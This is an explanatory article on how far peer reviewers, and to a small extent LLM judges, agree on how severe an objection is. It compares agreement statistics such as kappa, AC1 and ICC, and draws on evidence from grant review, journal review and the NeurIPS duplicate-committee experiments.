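# How Far Reviewers and Language Models Agree on the Severity of an Objection

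## What a severity grade is and how agreement on it is measured

In peer review, specialists examine a piece of work before someone acts on it, for example by publishing a paper, funding a project or releasing software. They list problems and usually indicate how much each one matters. An *objection* is one specific criticism. Its *severity grade* is a judgement of how much it matters, assuming it is correct, and *tiers* are the available grades, such as minor, major and fatal. Large language models now both raise and grade objections. An *AI reviewer* is a model that writes reviews, raising its own objections, and an *LLM judge* is a model that grades objections, whoever raised them.

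People act on these grades. An author repairs a fatal problem first, an editor may reject a paper over it, and a security team patches a critical flaw immediately and leaves a low-rated one for later. If a second competent judge would have chosen another tier, those decisions depend partly on who did the grading. *Inter-rater agreement* is how often different judges give the same item the same grade, or how close their grades are. Counting matches is an incomplete measure of it, because reviewers can disagree about several things at once and the number of matches depends heavily on how common each tier is.

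### Four questions about a missing control group

In an invented example, a study reports that an eight-week breathing course lowered anxiety in 60 volunteers, who filled in a questionnaire before and after. A reviewer objects that the study has no control group. Nobody answered the questionnaire twice without taking the course, so the improvement might have come with time alone.

Two reviewers can disagree about the severity of an objection only if both have considered it. If one reviewer raises a problem and the other writes only about the wording of the questionnaire, their reviews don't show a disagreement about severity. Reviewers often raise different problems. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists assess individual criticisms of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, and found that one human reviewer recovers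 only 25.8% of the items that another human raises. If a study counts unmentioned problems as ones the reviewer thought minor, it measures what reviewers noticed rather than how severe they thought the problems were.

An objection's *validity* is whether the problem it describes is real. The second reviewer may point to an appendix with results for 60 people on a waiting list, who never took the course. In that case the objection is false and has no severity to grade.

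Two reviewers can read a paper correctly and agree that it lacks a control group, but still disagree about how severe that flaw is. One calls it fatal because the paper's title states that the course being studied reduces anxiety. The other calls it minor because the paper describes the study as a pilot meant to find out whether people would finish the course.

Two reviewers who both grade an objection "major" can still recommend different verdicts, one rejection and the other a revision with a control group added. Two reviewers can also both recommend rejection, one over the control group and the other over the questionnaire. Kim and colleagues criticize studies that test AI reviewers by comparing their overall scores with human ones, because two reviews can reach the same recommendation from entirely different problems. Whether reviewers agree on a verdict is therefore poor evidence of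 whether they agree on severity.

Their own rating form separates validity from severity by asking scientists first whether a criticism is correct, and only then how significant it is, on a three-level scale. This excludes objections whose validity is disputed from the severity comparison, but omitting the validity question would probably be worse. If a form asks only about severity, judges who think an objection is mistaken will tend to choose the lowest level, and their disagreement about validity will appear in the data as disagreement about severity.

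### Percent agreement, kappa and AC1 on two tables

Suppose two judges grade the same 100 valid objections as either major or minor. Here are two possible outcomes, with the statistics for each.

| | Table A | Table B |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges chose major | 20 | 2 |
| Both judges chose minor | 50 | 80 |
| First major, second minor | 15 | 9 |
| First minor, second major | 15 | 9 |
| Percent agreement | 0.70 | 0.82 |
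| Cohen's kappa | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.45 | 0.78 |

*Percent agreement* is the number of matching grades divided by the number of items. It is 70 in 100 for Table A and 82 in 100 for Table B. The measure is easy to understand, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. In Table A, each judge calls 35 objections major. If both had picked their 35 at random, they would still have agreed, on average, on 12.25 major and 42.25 minor objections, or 54.5 in 100.

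*Cohen's kappa*, which dates from 1960, subtracts this free agreement and divides by the room left above it:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement. Pe is the agreement that two judges would reach if they graded independently but kept their own tier frequencies. If the first judge calls a share *a* of the objections major and the second a share *b*, then Pe = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means agreement below chance. For Table A, Pe = 0.35² + 0.65² = 0.545, and κ = (0.70 − 0.545) / 0.455 = 0.34.

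In Table B each judge calls only 11 objections major, so Pe = 0.11² + 0.89² = 0.804. Blind grading would have produced about 80 matches and these judges produced 82, which gives κ = 0.016 / 0.196 = 0.08. Kappa falls while raw agreement rises because two judges who call nearly everything minor will match on most objections, whatever they think of any particular one. That leaves little room to do better than blind grading. Of the 11 objections that the first judge called major, the second called 2 major, and blind grading would have given 1.2.

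*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines *Krippendorff's alpha* as α = 1 − Do/De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. With two judges and two tiers, alpha is almost equal to kappa. It also works for any number of judges, for ordered tiers, and for data with gaps, which makes it suitable for peer review, where judges seldom all grade every item. Like kappa, alpha is lower when grades are unevenly spread across the tiers.

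*Gwet's AC1* has the same form as kappa and a different baseline. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, reasons that chance agreement can arise only where at least one judge is guessing, and that judges guess on some unknown portion of the items and not on all of them. A guess between two tiers matches the other judge's grade half the time. Nobody can observe how often judges guess, so Gwet approximates it from the tier frequencies as 4p(1 − p), where p is the average share of items that the two judges put in one tier. That quantity is 1 when the tiers are evenly filled and shrinks towards 0 as one of them takes over. Half of it is the baseline:

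AC1 = (Po − 2p(1 − p)) / (1 − 2p(1 − p))

In Table A, p is 0.35, AC1's chance baseline is 0.455 and AC1 is 0.45. In Table B, p is 0.11, AC1's chance baseline is 0.196 and AC1 is 0.78. Kappa's chance baseline rises from 0.545 in Table A to 0.804 in Table B, while AC1's falls.

### The dispute over skewed tiers

Statisticians have argued for decades about which figure better describes data like those in Table B, 0.08 or 0.78. Severity data often resemble Table B, since fatal flaws are rarer than small ones.

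Critics of kappa object that it can be very low even when raters agree on almost every item. In an example from Gwet, two raters classified 125 people as positive or negative and agreed on 118 of them (94.4%), yet Scott's pi, a statistic closely related to kappa, was −0.03. The same happens with real data. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), an assessment of AI models for geographic data, two raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one attribute, but kappa was 0.00 because nearly all the scores were identical.

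When most grades fall in one category, a low kappa is also sensitive to small changes in the counts. If the judges in Table B shared 4 majors instead of 2, leaving 7 splits each way and 82 shared minors, kappa would rise from 0.08 to 0.28, while AC1 would rise from 0.78 to 0.83. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites simulations by Konstantinidis, Le and Gao with several raters and two categories, in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa did.

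The case against AC1 is at least as serious. *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* (Vach and Gerke, 2023) shows that when two raters have the same tier frequencies, AC1's baseline is the rate of *disagreement* expected if they judged independently. (This is why 0.545 and 0.455 above add up to 1, as do 0.804 and 0.196.) For a fixed rate of agreement, AC1 therefore rises as the tier frequencies become more uneven, even though uneven frequencies make agreement easier. In the paper's starkest example, two raters each rate 90% of the items positive and disagree on 20% of items, the most those frequencies allow. Kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76.

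By the same check, two judges who picked their 11 majors in Table B at random would get an AC1 of about 0.76, so the table's 0.78 is only slightly better than random picking.

*Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022) compared kappa with other agreement measures on a million two-by-two tables and favored AC1, calling kappa a poor estimator of agreement. But its benchmark was a coefficient named G, which for two categories is twice the percent agreement minus one. Kappa was bound to do badly against G because it corrects for skew and G does not.

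Agreement measures differ in how they define chance agreement. *Multi-Label Agreement* explains that chance agreement cannot be observed, so it has to be estimated from a model of how judges would have graded without any real agreement between them. Gwet's model assumes that every grade is either a guess or correct, so two judges who are both sure of their grades never disagree. That assumption may suit diagnosis, where there is a correct answer, but it fits severity badly, because two reviewers can both be certain about the missing control group and still choose different tiers.

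Defenders of kappa accept that it falls when items are very similar, and they consider the drop informative. *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) contrasts Gwet's view with a 2002 remark by Kraemer and colleagues that high reliability is very hard to achieve in a very homogeneous population. If 9 in 10 objections are plainly minor, the sample barely tests whether graders can tell levels of severity apart.

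De Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013) argue in *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* that kappa and percent agreement serve different needs, because kappa is a relative measure of how well raters tell items apart and percent agreement is an absolute measure. They recommend *specific agreement*, which is calculated for each category and shows how often one judge chose a tier when the other did. It is 57% for major and 77% for minor in Table A, and 18% for major and 90% for minor in Table B. An editor who wants to know whether a second reviewer would confirm a "major" needs the 18% figure, which can't be inferred from 0.82 or 0.78. Kappa's 0.08 is a better warning here, though a rough one because there are so few majors.

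### Near misses and steady differences

With three or more tiers, some disagreements are larger than others. If one reviewer grades the missing control group major and another grades it fatal, they are closer than if they had chosen minor and fatal. *Weighted kappa* accounts for this by multiplying each disagreement by a weight that increases with the distance between the grades. It is 1 minus the ratio of the weighted disagreement observed to the weighted disagreement expected by chance. Linear weights are proportional to how many tiers apart the grades are (1, 2, 3), and quadratic weights are proportional to the square of that number (1, 4, 9).

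The same ratings can give very different values of kappa depending on how disagreements are weighted. Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, analyse how two neurologists sorted the records of 149 patients in Winnipeg into four ordered classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. The neurologists chose the same class for 64 patients and were one class apart on 64, two apart on 17 and three apart on 4. Kappa for these ratings is 0.21 without weights, 0.38 with linear weights and 0.52 with quadratic weights, so a weighted kappa is very hard to interpret unless the weights are reported.

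Quadratic-weighted kappa barely penalizes ratings that are one level apart. In the geospatial assessment, it was 0.912 for how easy the models were to obtain and run. The raters' disagreements were all between the same two neighbouring levels, and they resolved them by discussion. On a severity scale, the importance of a one-tier difference depends on which tiers are involved, since it may determine whether an editor rejects the paper.

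Some judges are harsher than others. On a four-tier scale from 1 (trivial) to 4 (fatal), one reviewer might grade five objections 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, while a harsher colleague grades the same five 2, 2, 3, 3, 4. The correlation between their grades is a perfect 1, but they never agree, and kappa is −0.32. This steady tendency to grade higher or lower is called a *leniency difference*, unlike random scatter, where the judges differ in both directions. Correlation cannot detect a leniency difference, so it is weak evidence that an LLM judge grades as people do.

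The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the items and not from the people rating them. It has two main versions. The consistency version ignores constant offsets between raters, while the absolute-agreement version counts them as error. (Further versions describe the average of several raters.) For the five objections above, the consistency ICC is 1.00 and the absolute-agreement ICC is 0.58. Tinsley and Weiss (1975), in *Interrater Reliability and Agreement of Subjective Judgments*, give a more extreme example, in which three judges use a nine-point scale and their scores differ only by a constant two points from one judge to the next. The consistency ICC is again 1.00, but the absolute-agreement ICC is 0.18. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, advise computing both versions, because a consistency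 ICC above the absolute-agreement one indicates a systematic difference between raters.

On a two-tier scale, an offset between two judges can be found by counting how many of their disagreements go each way. Table A has 15 each way, which is scatter. If the first judge had been harsher in all 30, percent agreement would still be 0.70 and AC1 still 0.45, and kappa would have risen slightly, to 0.40. The neurologists' disagreements went mostly one way. They differed on 85 Winnipeg patients, and in 70 of those cases the Winnipeg doctor leaned more towards multiple sclerosis.

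The distinction matters because a difference in leniency can be partly corrected. Stemler (2004), in *A Comparison of Consensus, Consistency, and Measurement Approaches to Estimating Interrater Reliability*, describes adding the missing points to every score from the harsher judge. But judges may also differ in how much of the scale they use, and adding a constant does not correct that. If one reviewer ranks all the objections to a paper, the reviewer's leniency does not change their order. But journals send different papers to different reviewers, so differences in leniency partly determine which paper is judged to have a fatal flaw. Tinsley and Weiss would count these differences as error in that situation, which seems right for most severity grading.

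*Adjacent agreement* is the share of items on which two grades differ by at most one tier. It is a reasonable measure on long scales, where judges can't be expected to make fine distinctions, but it is not very informative on short ones. With two tiers it is always 100%. With three, two judges disagree only when one grades an item minor and the other grades it fatal, so judges who chose tiers uniformly at random would score 78%. They would score 63% with four tiers and 39% with seven.

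Stemler remarks that on a scale from 1 to 4, adjacent agreement (the share of cases in which two grades differ by at most one point) would be surprising if it fell below 90%. The neurologists reached 86% for the Winnipeg patients, although they gave the same diagnosis for only 43%. If they had graded independently, using each grade as often as they actually did, their adjacent agreement would still have been 65%. The harsh reviewer and the milder colleague never give the same grade, but their adjacent agreement is 100% because their grades always differ by one point.

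### The words attached to kappa

Papers commonly describe kappa values in words taken from the multiple sclerosis paper. Landis and Koch described agreement as slight if kappa lies between 0 and 0.20, fair if it lies between 0.21 and 0.40, and moderate if it lies between 0.41 and 0.60. Values from 0.61 up to 0.80 count as substantial, and anything higher as almost perfect. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing their one example. They did not base the cut-offs on any study of consequences. The plain kappa for the Winnipeg patients, 0.208 before rounding, falls in the gap between the slight and fair ranges.

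*Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a teaching text, compares the scale with a later one by Altman, which replaces "slight" with "poor" and "substantial" with "good". It adds that what counts as good agreement depends on how the assessment will be used. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a survey of agreement measures for language research, also notes that the thresholds are not universally accepted.

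Applying kappa's verbal labels to AC1 makes matters worse. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran, Wedding and Gwet (2013) report a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757 for the same doctors' diagnoses of one personality disorder in the same patients. They read the first as moderate agreement and the second as substantial. Vach and Gerke object to using the labels this way, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* repeats the warning for radiologists.

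Kappa depends on how often raters use each tier, so Stemler holds that kappas from different studies cannot be meaningfully compared unless those frequencies are the same. The raters in Kim and colleagues' study reached a kappa of 0.31 on significance, which is close to the 0.34 of Table A and "fair" by either list of labels. How good that agreement is depends on how many of the criticisms they thought significant.

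## Reviewers of the same grant application or manuscript

Most of the evidence on agreement between human reviewers comes from the records of funders and journals, which routinely ask several specialists to assess the same document. Nearly all of it concerns overall scores. Reviewers seldom grade their objections individually, so a score combines the severity of the problems with the strengths the reviewer saw. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) came closer than most to measuring severity, because they compared reviewers' scores with the weaknesses those reviewers had written down.

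### Scores and weaknesses in 25 NIH applications

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds research projects mainly through a grant called the R01. Usually three scientists first read an application, write down its strengths and weaknesses, and score it from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor). A larger panel then discusses it. Pier and colleagues reproduced this process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications, all of which the NIH had funded, some only after a revision. Most reviewers scored two applications, for a total of 83 scores.

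The ICC of those scores was 0, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.14. Two scores for the same application were no more alike than two for different applications. The number of strengths or weaknesses one reviewer listed in a written critique also did not help predict how many another reviewer would list.

The researchers also looked at how reviewers turned a list of weaknesses into a score. According to *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018), a news article from their university, they were surprised to find that individual reviewers were consistent with themselves, but different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses.

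In an invented example, one reviewer lists two weaknesses in a first application and scores it 2, then lists five in a second and scores it 4. A second reviewer counts the same number of weaknesses in each application but scores them 4 and 7. Each reviewer follows a rule, and they rank the applications in the same order. But a 4 means five weaknesses to the first reviewer and two to the second, so a funder can't directly compare their scores.

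The counts alone don't establish that reviewers weigh the same weakness differently. A count treats a missing control group and an unclear paragraph as one weakness each, and two reviewers who each list three weaknesses may have listed six different ones. Their scores could then differ because they found problems of different severity, even if they would have graded any single problem alike. To separate these explanations, a study has to show every reviewer the same weaknesses.

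### The same weaknesses in front of 605 reviewers

Schmaling and Gallo (2024), in *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, wrote short summaries of an application's strengths and weaknesses, like those a lead reviewer prepares for an NIH panel, and had 605 experienced reviewers score them. Every reviewer scored one summary that described no weaknesses. About 200 reviewers scored each of three others: one described a risk in the scientific approach, one a risk in the investigator, and one both.

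| Weaknesses in the statement | Most common overall score | Reviewers who chose it | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 55% | 0.93 |
| Investigator | 2 | 39% | 1.00 |
| Approach | 3 | 30% | 1.35 |
| Approach and investigator | 5 | 29% | 1.35 |

These reviewers had no application to consult, so they could neither find further problems nor check whether the stated ones were real. They still disagreed, and they disagreed more when the statement described a weakness. In the version where only the approach was risky, just 24% chose the most common score for the approach. This is much better evidence than the NIH counts that people differ on how serious the same weakness is. The scale explains part of the difference from the flawless statement, whose scores clustered around 2 and had little room to spread towards 1.

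Schmaling and Gallo also report ICCs of 0.61 for the flawless statement and 0.26 to 0.28 for the others. They calculated these across the six scores that each reviewer gave a single statement (one overall and five for separate criteria), so the figures are not comparable with an ICC across applications.

Two weeks later, 83 of the reviewers scored the same statements again. The ICC here measures whether reviewers who were harsher than their colleagues the first time were harsher again. For the overall score, it was 0.61 on the flawless statement, 0.62 when both approach and investigator were risky, 0.53 for the risky investigator and 0.00 for the risky approach. Only 26 to 30 people reread each flawed statement, so the individual values are very uncertain. They suggest that some disagreement about severity comes from reviewers being inconsistent in their own grading rather than from settled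 differences of opinion.

Discussion makes scores converge, but only among the reviewers who take part in it. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, describe four mock panels that assessed an overlapping set of the 25 applications. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.08 among individual reviewers before discussion. After discussion it was 0.67 within panels and −0.05 between them. Each panel seems to have settled on its own meaning for the scores. The panels spent about 31 minutes in total discussing what particular scores meant, and those that did this more converged more, although four panels are too few to draw much from the correlation.

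### Whether the applications were too alike

The main objection to the ICC of zero that Pier's team found is that the 25 applications were all good. In *When zero may not be zero*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) point out that an ICC depends on how much the applications differ, because it is the share of the variance that comes from those differences. Suppose differences between applications contribute 0.34 to the variance and everything else, counted as error, contributes 0.66. The ICC is then 0.34. If removing the weaker applications reduces the contribution from differences to 0.07 and the error stays the same, the ICC falls to 0.10, although the reviewers are no more careless than before. Erosheva and colleagues put the applications that Pier's team used in roughly the top 18% of submissions.

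They demonstrated the effect with scores given before any panel discussion, using a random sample of 2,076 R01 applications from all levels of quality and 72 applications reviewed by the American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS). Across all applications, the single-reviewer ICC was 0.34 for the NIH and 0.37 for AIBS. When they kept only the best applications, the estimate dropped to zero or almost zero for subsets smaller than about 70% of the total. They add that with only two or three reviewers per application, the usual estimation method can return exactly zero when the true value is above zero.

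Their subsets probably exaggerate the effect. They selected the applications with the best average scores, then measured agreement in those same scores. Selecting this way forces the averages close together, including whatever part of them was luck. In the mock panels, earlier NIH reviewers had selected the applications and new reviewers scored them. If quality and error both follow normal distributions, and three earlier reviewers with a single-reviewer ICC of 0.34 picked the top 18%, the ICC among new reviewers should be about 0.21. With error-free selection, it should be about 0.10. Only the second figure lies within the interval of 0 to 0.14. The narrow range therefore accounts for much of the drop from 0.34 to 0, but perhaps not all of it.

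Studies of wider pools of proposals found agreement above zero. In *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants*, Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel (2012) analysed 23,414 ratings of 8,329 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund, with no restriction on quality. The ICC for one reviewer was 0.26, ranging from 0.18 in the biosciences to 0.32 in the humanities. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) found values from 0.18 to 0.29 at four Norwegian funders.

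*How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019) provides an intermediate case. In the study, 412 scientists each reviewed three of 48 R01 applications, about 26 reviewers per application. The NIH had rejected half of these versions but later funded revised ones. The average of three reviewers' scores had an estimated reliability of 0.2, which implies about 0.08 for a single reviewer. Reaching 0.5 would take 12 reviewers. Significance was among the hardest criteria to agree on, needing 17 to 21 reviewers, and the investigator's merit was the easiest. The researchers suspect that reviewers judged investigators by counting their publications and grants.

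| Study | Applications | ICC, one reviewer | ICC, average of reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erosheva and colleagues, AIBS | 72, full range | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Erosheva and colleagues, NIH | 2,076, full range | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| Mutz and colleagues | 8,329, full range | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Hesselberg and colleagues | 24,690, four funders | 0.18–0.29 | 0.50–0.65 |
| Forscher and colleagues | 48, all funded in the end | about 0.08 | 0.20 |
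| Pier and colleagues | 25, all funded in the end | 0 | 0 |

The averages in the last column are over roughly three to five reviewers. Erosheva and colleagues call agreement above 0.6 good, by a common rule of thumb, and conclude that peer review is not arbitrary. That conclusion seems right for a funder that averages three scores. But when one reviewer calls an objection "major", the author has no average to rely on. Even in the wider pools, between 63% and 82% of the variation in single reviewers' scores comes from something other than the application.

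Funders also make their hardest decisions within this narrow range, because they can easily discard weak applications but then have to choose among good ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, a study of funding applications, set a hypothetical funding line and found that pairs of reviewers agreed on which side of it an application fell for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top ones. Some of that gap is arithmetic, because two reviewers will match less often on whichever verdict is less common. The same effect applies to the specific agreement figures for a rare "major".

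The European Union's Marie Curie fellowships and training grants are an apparent exception. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* (Pina, Hren and Marušić, 2015) reports very high agreement among reviewers and attributes it partly to the high quality of the proposals. It measures agreement by the average deviation, which is how many points, on average, a score lies from the mean for that proposal. When almost every proposal deserves a high score, reviewers can give similar scores and still be unable to tell the proposals apart. A uniformly strong pool should therefore lower an ICC, even when the average deviation is small.

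### What predicts disagreement at four Norwegian funders

Hesselberg and colleagues used the same measure to examine which features of reviewers and applications are associated with disagreement. Their study was a registered report, so outside reviewers approved the questions and methods before the analysis began. They collected 134,991 reviews from 2013 to 2024 and analysed 89,284 of them, after removing incomplete records and applications with fewer than two reviews of the same type. On a scale from 1 to 7, scores differed from the mean for their application by an average of 0.57 points.

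| Feature | Change in disagreement, in points | Relative to the average of 0.57 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside experts, compared with other in-depth reviewers | +0.088 | 15% |
| Humanities, compared with mathematics and natural sciences | +0.072 | 13% |
| Ten years later | −0.07 | 12% |
| In-depth review, compared with an ordinary panel member's | −0.032 | 6% |
| More varied grant sizes within a programme (one standard deviation) | −0.013 | 2% |
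| Reviewers all of one gender, compared with half and half | −0.01 | 2% |
| More varied reviewer ages (one standard deviation) | +0.007 | 1% |

The size of the grant requested and the share of young reviewers had no significant effect. Of 15 predictions, the data supported four and significantly contradicted another four. The largest effect was one of the contradictions. Specialists in an application's subject agreed less, although the researchers had expected them to agree more. The researchers suggest that experts notice more of the methodological questions that informed people disagree about, though the funders may also have sent experts the most complicated applications.

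Even these small effects need some caution, because the predictors did not include the number of reviewers, which affects the average deviation. When there are fewer reviewers, each score pulls the mean more strongly towards itself, so the average deviation is smaller. For normally distributed scores, going from two reviewers to four raises the expected deviation by about 22%, more than any effect in the table, even if the underlying disagreement between reviewers stays the same.

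Differences in leniency mattered little at these funders. Stable habits of individual reviewers accounted for 3.1% of the variation in disagreement, and when Hesselberg and colleagues rescaled every reviewer's scores to remove harshness and generosity, disagreement fell by only 0.009 points, or about 1.5%. Another 24% of the variation lay between applications, because some divided their reviewers more than others did. A further 55% was residual variation, which includes both a particular reviewer's reaction to a particular application and whatever would change if the same person scored it on another day. The data cannot separate those two because each reviewer scored an application only once.

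The Norwegian figures also show range restriction. Foundation Dam, a health funder, had the lowest disagreement of the four, at 0.54 points, but also the lowest ICC, at 0.18. The Kavli Trust had more disagreement, at 1.00 points, but a higher ICC, at 0.26. Scores at Dam were bunched together (a standard deviation of 0.84, against 1.64 at Kavli), so small disagreements were enough to obscure the differences between applications. Anyone comparing severity grades across studies could draw opposite conclusions from these two funders, depending on whether they looked at disagreement or the ICC.

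### Reviewers of the same manuscript

Journal reviewers agree about as poorly as grant reviewers. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 70 agreement coefficients from 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts, including conference abstracts. The mean ICC was 0.34 and the mean kappa was 0.17. If two reviewers would agree on half of all manuscripts by chance, a kappa of 0.17 means they agree on 58.5%.

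The 0.34 estimate is probably too high. It comes from a model that allows true agreement to differ between studies. A model that assumes one common value, and so gives large studies more weight, produces an estimate of 0.23. Larger studies reported lower agreement, which Bornmann and colleagues interpret as publication bias, since small studies that find low agreement are less likely to be published. Studies that did not describe their rating scale also reported higher agreement than those that did. Neither scientific discipline nor hiding the authors' names from reviewers made a detectable difference to agreement.

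Some researchers don't regard low agreement as a fault. Bailar, quoted by Bornmann and colleagues, took too much agreement as a sign that an editor had chosen reviewers who were too alike. An editor who picks a statistician and a clinician wants them to notice different things. This is a good defence of reviewers who raise different objections. It is weaker when one reviewer calls an objection fatal and another calls the same objection minor, because the author still has to know whether to repair the paper or abandon it.

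Reviewers of the same manuscript usually seem to raise different objections. Fiske and Fogg reported in 1990 that two independent reviews of the same paper typically had no critical point in common. *Does the Need for Agreement Among Reviewers Inhibit the Publication* cites this finding in discussing whether editors should require consensus. Independent reviews therefore contain very few pairs of severity grades for the same objection, so the ICC and kappa for manuscripts are weak evidence about agreement on severity.

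## The NeurIPS experiments with two committees

Individual reviewers agree poorly about grant applications and manuscripts, but most decisions combine several reviewers' opinions with an editor's or chair's judgement. In 2014 and 2021, the organizers of the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a large machine-learning conference, measured how reproducible these combined decisions are. They put about a tenth of each year's submissions through the whole review process twice, with separate committees.

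### One paper, two committees

At NeurIPS, several reviewers score each paper, and an area chair, a senior researcher, reads their reviews and recommends a verdict. *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) describes the later experiment. The organizers picked papers at random, assigned each one two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, and divided them at random into two committees, one for each copy of the paper. The committees did not know that a second copy existed, but the authors did, and the organizers asked them to answer each set of reviews independently. When the initial reviews came out, 882 duplicated papers were still under review.

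| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Average acceptance rate | 25% | 22.7% |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| The same share for random committees | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

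The 2014 correlation comes from *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), a proposal for redesigning conference review, and the 2021 one comes from Huang's *The Review Lottery* (2026). Both are correlations between committees' average scores, not individual reviewers' scores. Huang calculates that if each committee had four reviewers, the usual number that year, the 2021 figure implies a reliability of about 0.26 for a single reviewer. This is no higher than the single-reviewer ICCs from wide pools of grant proposals.

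### The random-committee baseline

In 2021, one set of committees accepted 206 of the duplicated papers and the other accepted 195. Both accepted 99 papers, they disagreed on 203, and both rejected the remaining 580, counting withdrawn papers as rejected.

If both committees had accepted papers at random, each with a probability of 0.227, the chance of the first accepting a paper and the second rejecting it would be 0.227 × 0.773, or about 0.175. The reverse would be equally likely, so they would disagree on 35.1% of papers. The real committees disagreed on 23.0%, about a third less. Beygelzimer and colleagues call this a relative improvement over the random baseline, but it is essentially kappa, 1 − 0.230/0.351 = 0.34. The 2014 figures give 0.31. Both are higher than the mean kappa of 0.17 for journal reviewers, as expected when each decision draws on several people.

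Huang's 95% confidence intervals for the share of papers on which the two committees disagreed are 19.2% to 32.6% in 2014 and 20.2% to 25.8% in 2021. The intervals overlap, so the experiments provide no evidence that the consistency of decisions changed as the conference grew.

People have interpreted these counts very differently. *Quick comments on the NIPS experiment* (2014), a blog post from the weeks after the first experiment, reports Eric Price's argument that the right measure is the share of one committee's accepted papers that the other rejected. In 2021 that was 203 of 401 acceptances, or 50.6%. If the committees had decided at random, it would have been 77.3%. The 50.6% is 1 minus the specific agreement on acceptance, which was 49.4%. Specific agreement on rejection was 85.1%, so acceptances depended much more on luck than rejections did.

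In the 2021 experiment, authors withdrew 118 duplicated papers after seeing the initial reviews, and the 23.0% disagreement rate counts these as agreements. Huang leaves them out and gets 203 splits among 764 papers, or 26.6%. Leaving them out also raises the acceptance rate and lowers the chance-corrected agreement from 0.34 to 0.31. But some authors put more effort into defending the copy with the better scores, and for 50 papers they commented only on that copy. This probably pushed some verdicts further apart than they would have been with two ordinary committees.

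Huang also tried to reproduce the 2021 result by simulation, using scores from ICLR, another machine-learning conference. With four reviewers per committee and a fixed rule for turning scores into verdicts, pairs of simulated committees disagreed on 21.9% of papers. Adding randomness to the verdicts raised this to 25.7%, close to the observed 26.6%. Area chairs may therefore add disagreement when they turn scores into decisions, though Huang treats the added amount as an upper limit. *APRES* (2026) reports that language models are more consistent in a similar test, but models can agree with one another without agreeing with people.

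### Papers near the cut-off

In 2021, area chairs sorted accepted papers into posters, spotlights and orals, in rising order of prominence, and marked whether a paper could be "bumped up" or "bumped down" a level. These labels show how many of the split verdicts came from papers close to the threshold for acceptance.

Beygelzimer and colleagues recounted the splits with a more tolerant rule. They no longer counted a split if the accepting chair had said the paper could be bumped down. They also didn't count one if the rejection could be bumped up and the other chair had accepted the paper as a poster and seen no case for a spotlight. This lowered the inconsistency rate from 23.0% to 16.0%, removing about 62 of the 203 splits.

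For those papers, the cut-off made a small difference of opinion look like a complete reversal. The same can happen when one reviewer grades an objection fatal and another grades it major. A label for borderline cases would show how close the two reviewers were.

But about 141 splits remained, roughly 70% of the total, in which the accepting chair had not marked the paper as one that could be bumped down. The reduction to 16.0% also overstates the improvement, because a more tolerant rule would also reduce disagreement between random committees. Beygelzimer and colleagues give no random baseline for the 16.0%, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.34 for ordinary verdicts. The labels contain some errors too. Chairs who changed a verdict late did not always update the label, and nine duplicated papers seem to have ended up as rejections that could be bumped down.

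Two committees may also disagree about which papers are borderline. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, analysed 298 of the duplicated papers and found that the spread of scores in one committee barely predicted the spread in the other (a correlation of 0.09). Reviewers' scores are not the same as a chair's label, but this result is a reason for caution about treating "borderline" as a stable property of a paper.

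Moving the cut-off has uneven effects. If the conference had rejected every poster that could be bumped down, the improvement over random committees would have dropped from about a third to a quarter. Accepting every rejected paper that could be bumped up would have left it at about a third. The top levels were the least reproducible. One set of committees chose 29 papers for spotlights or orals and the other chose 25, with only 3 in common. Raw agreement is still 95%, but kappa is 0.08. (Beygelzimer and colleagues give an improvement of only 3% over chance, but these counts work out at about 8%.)

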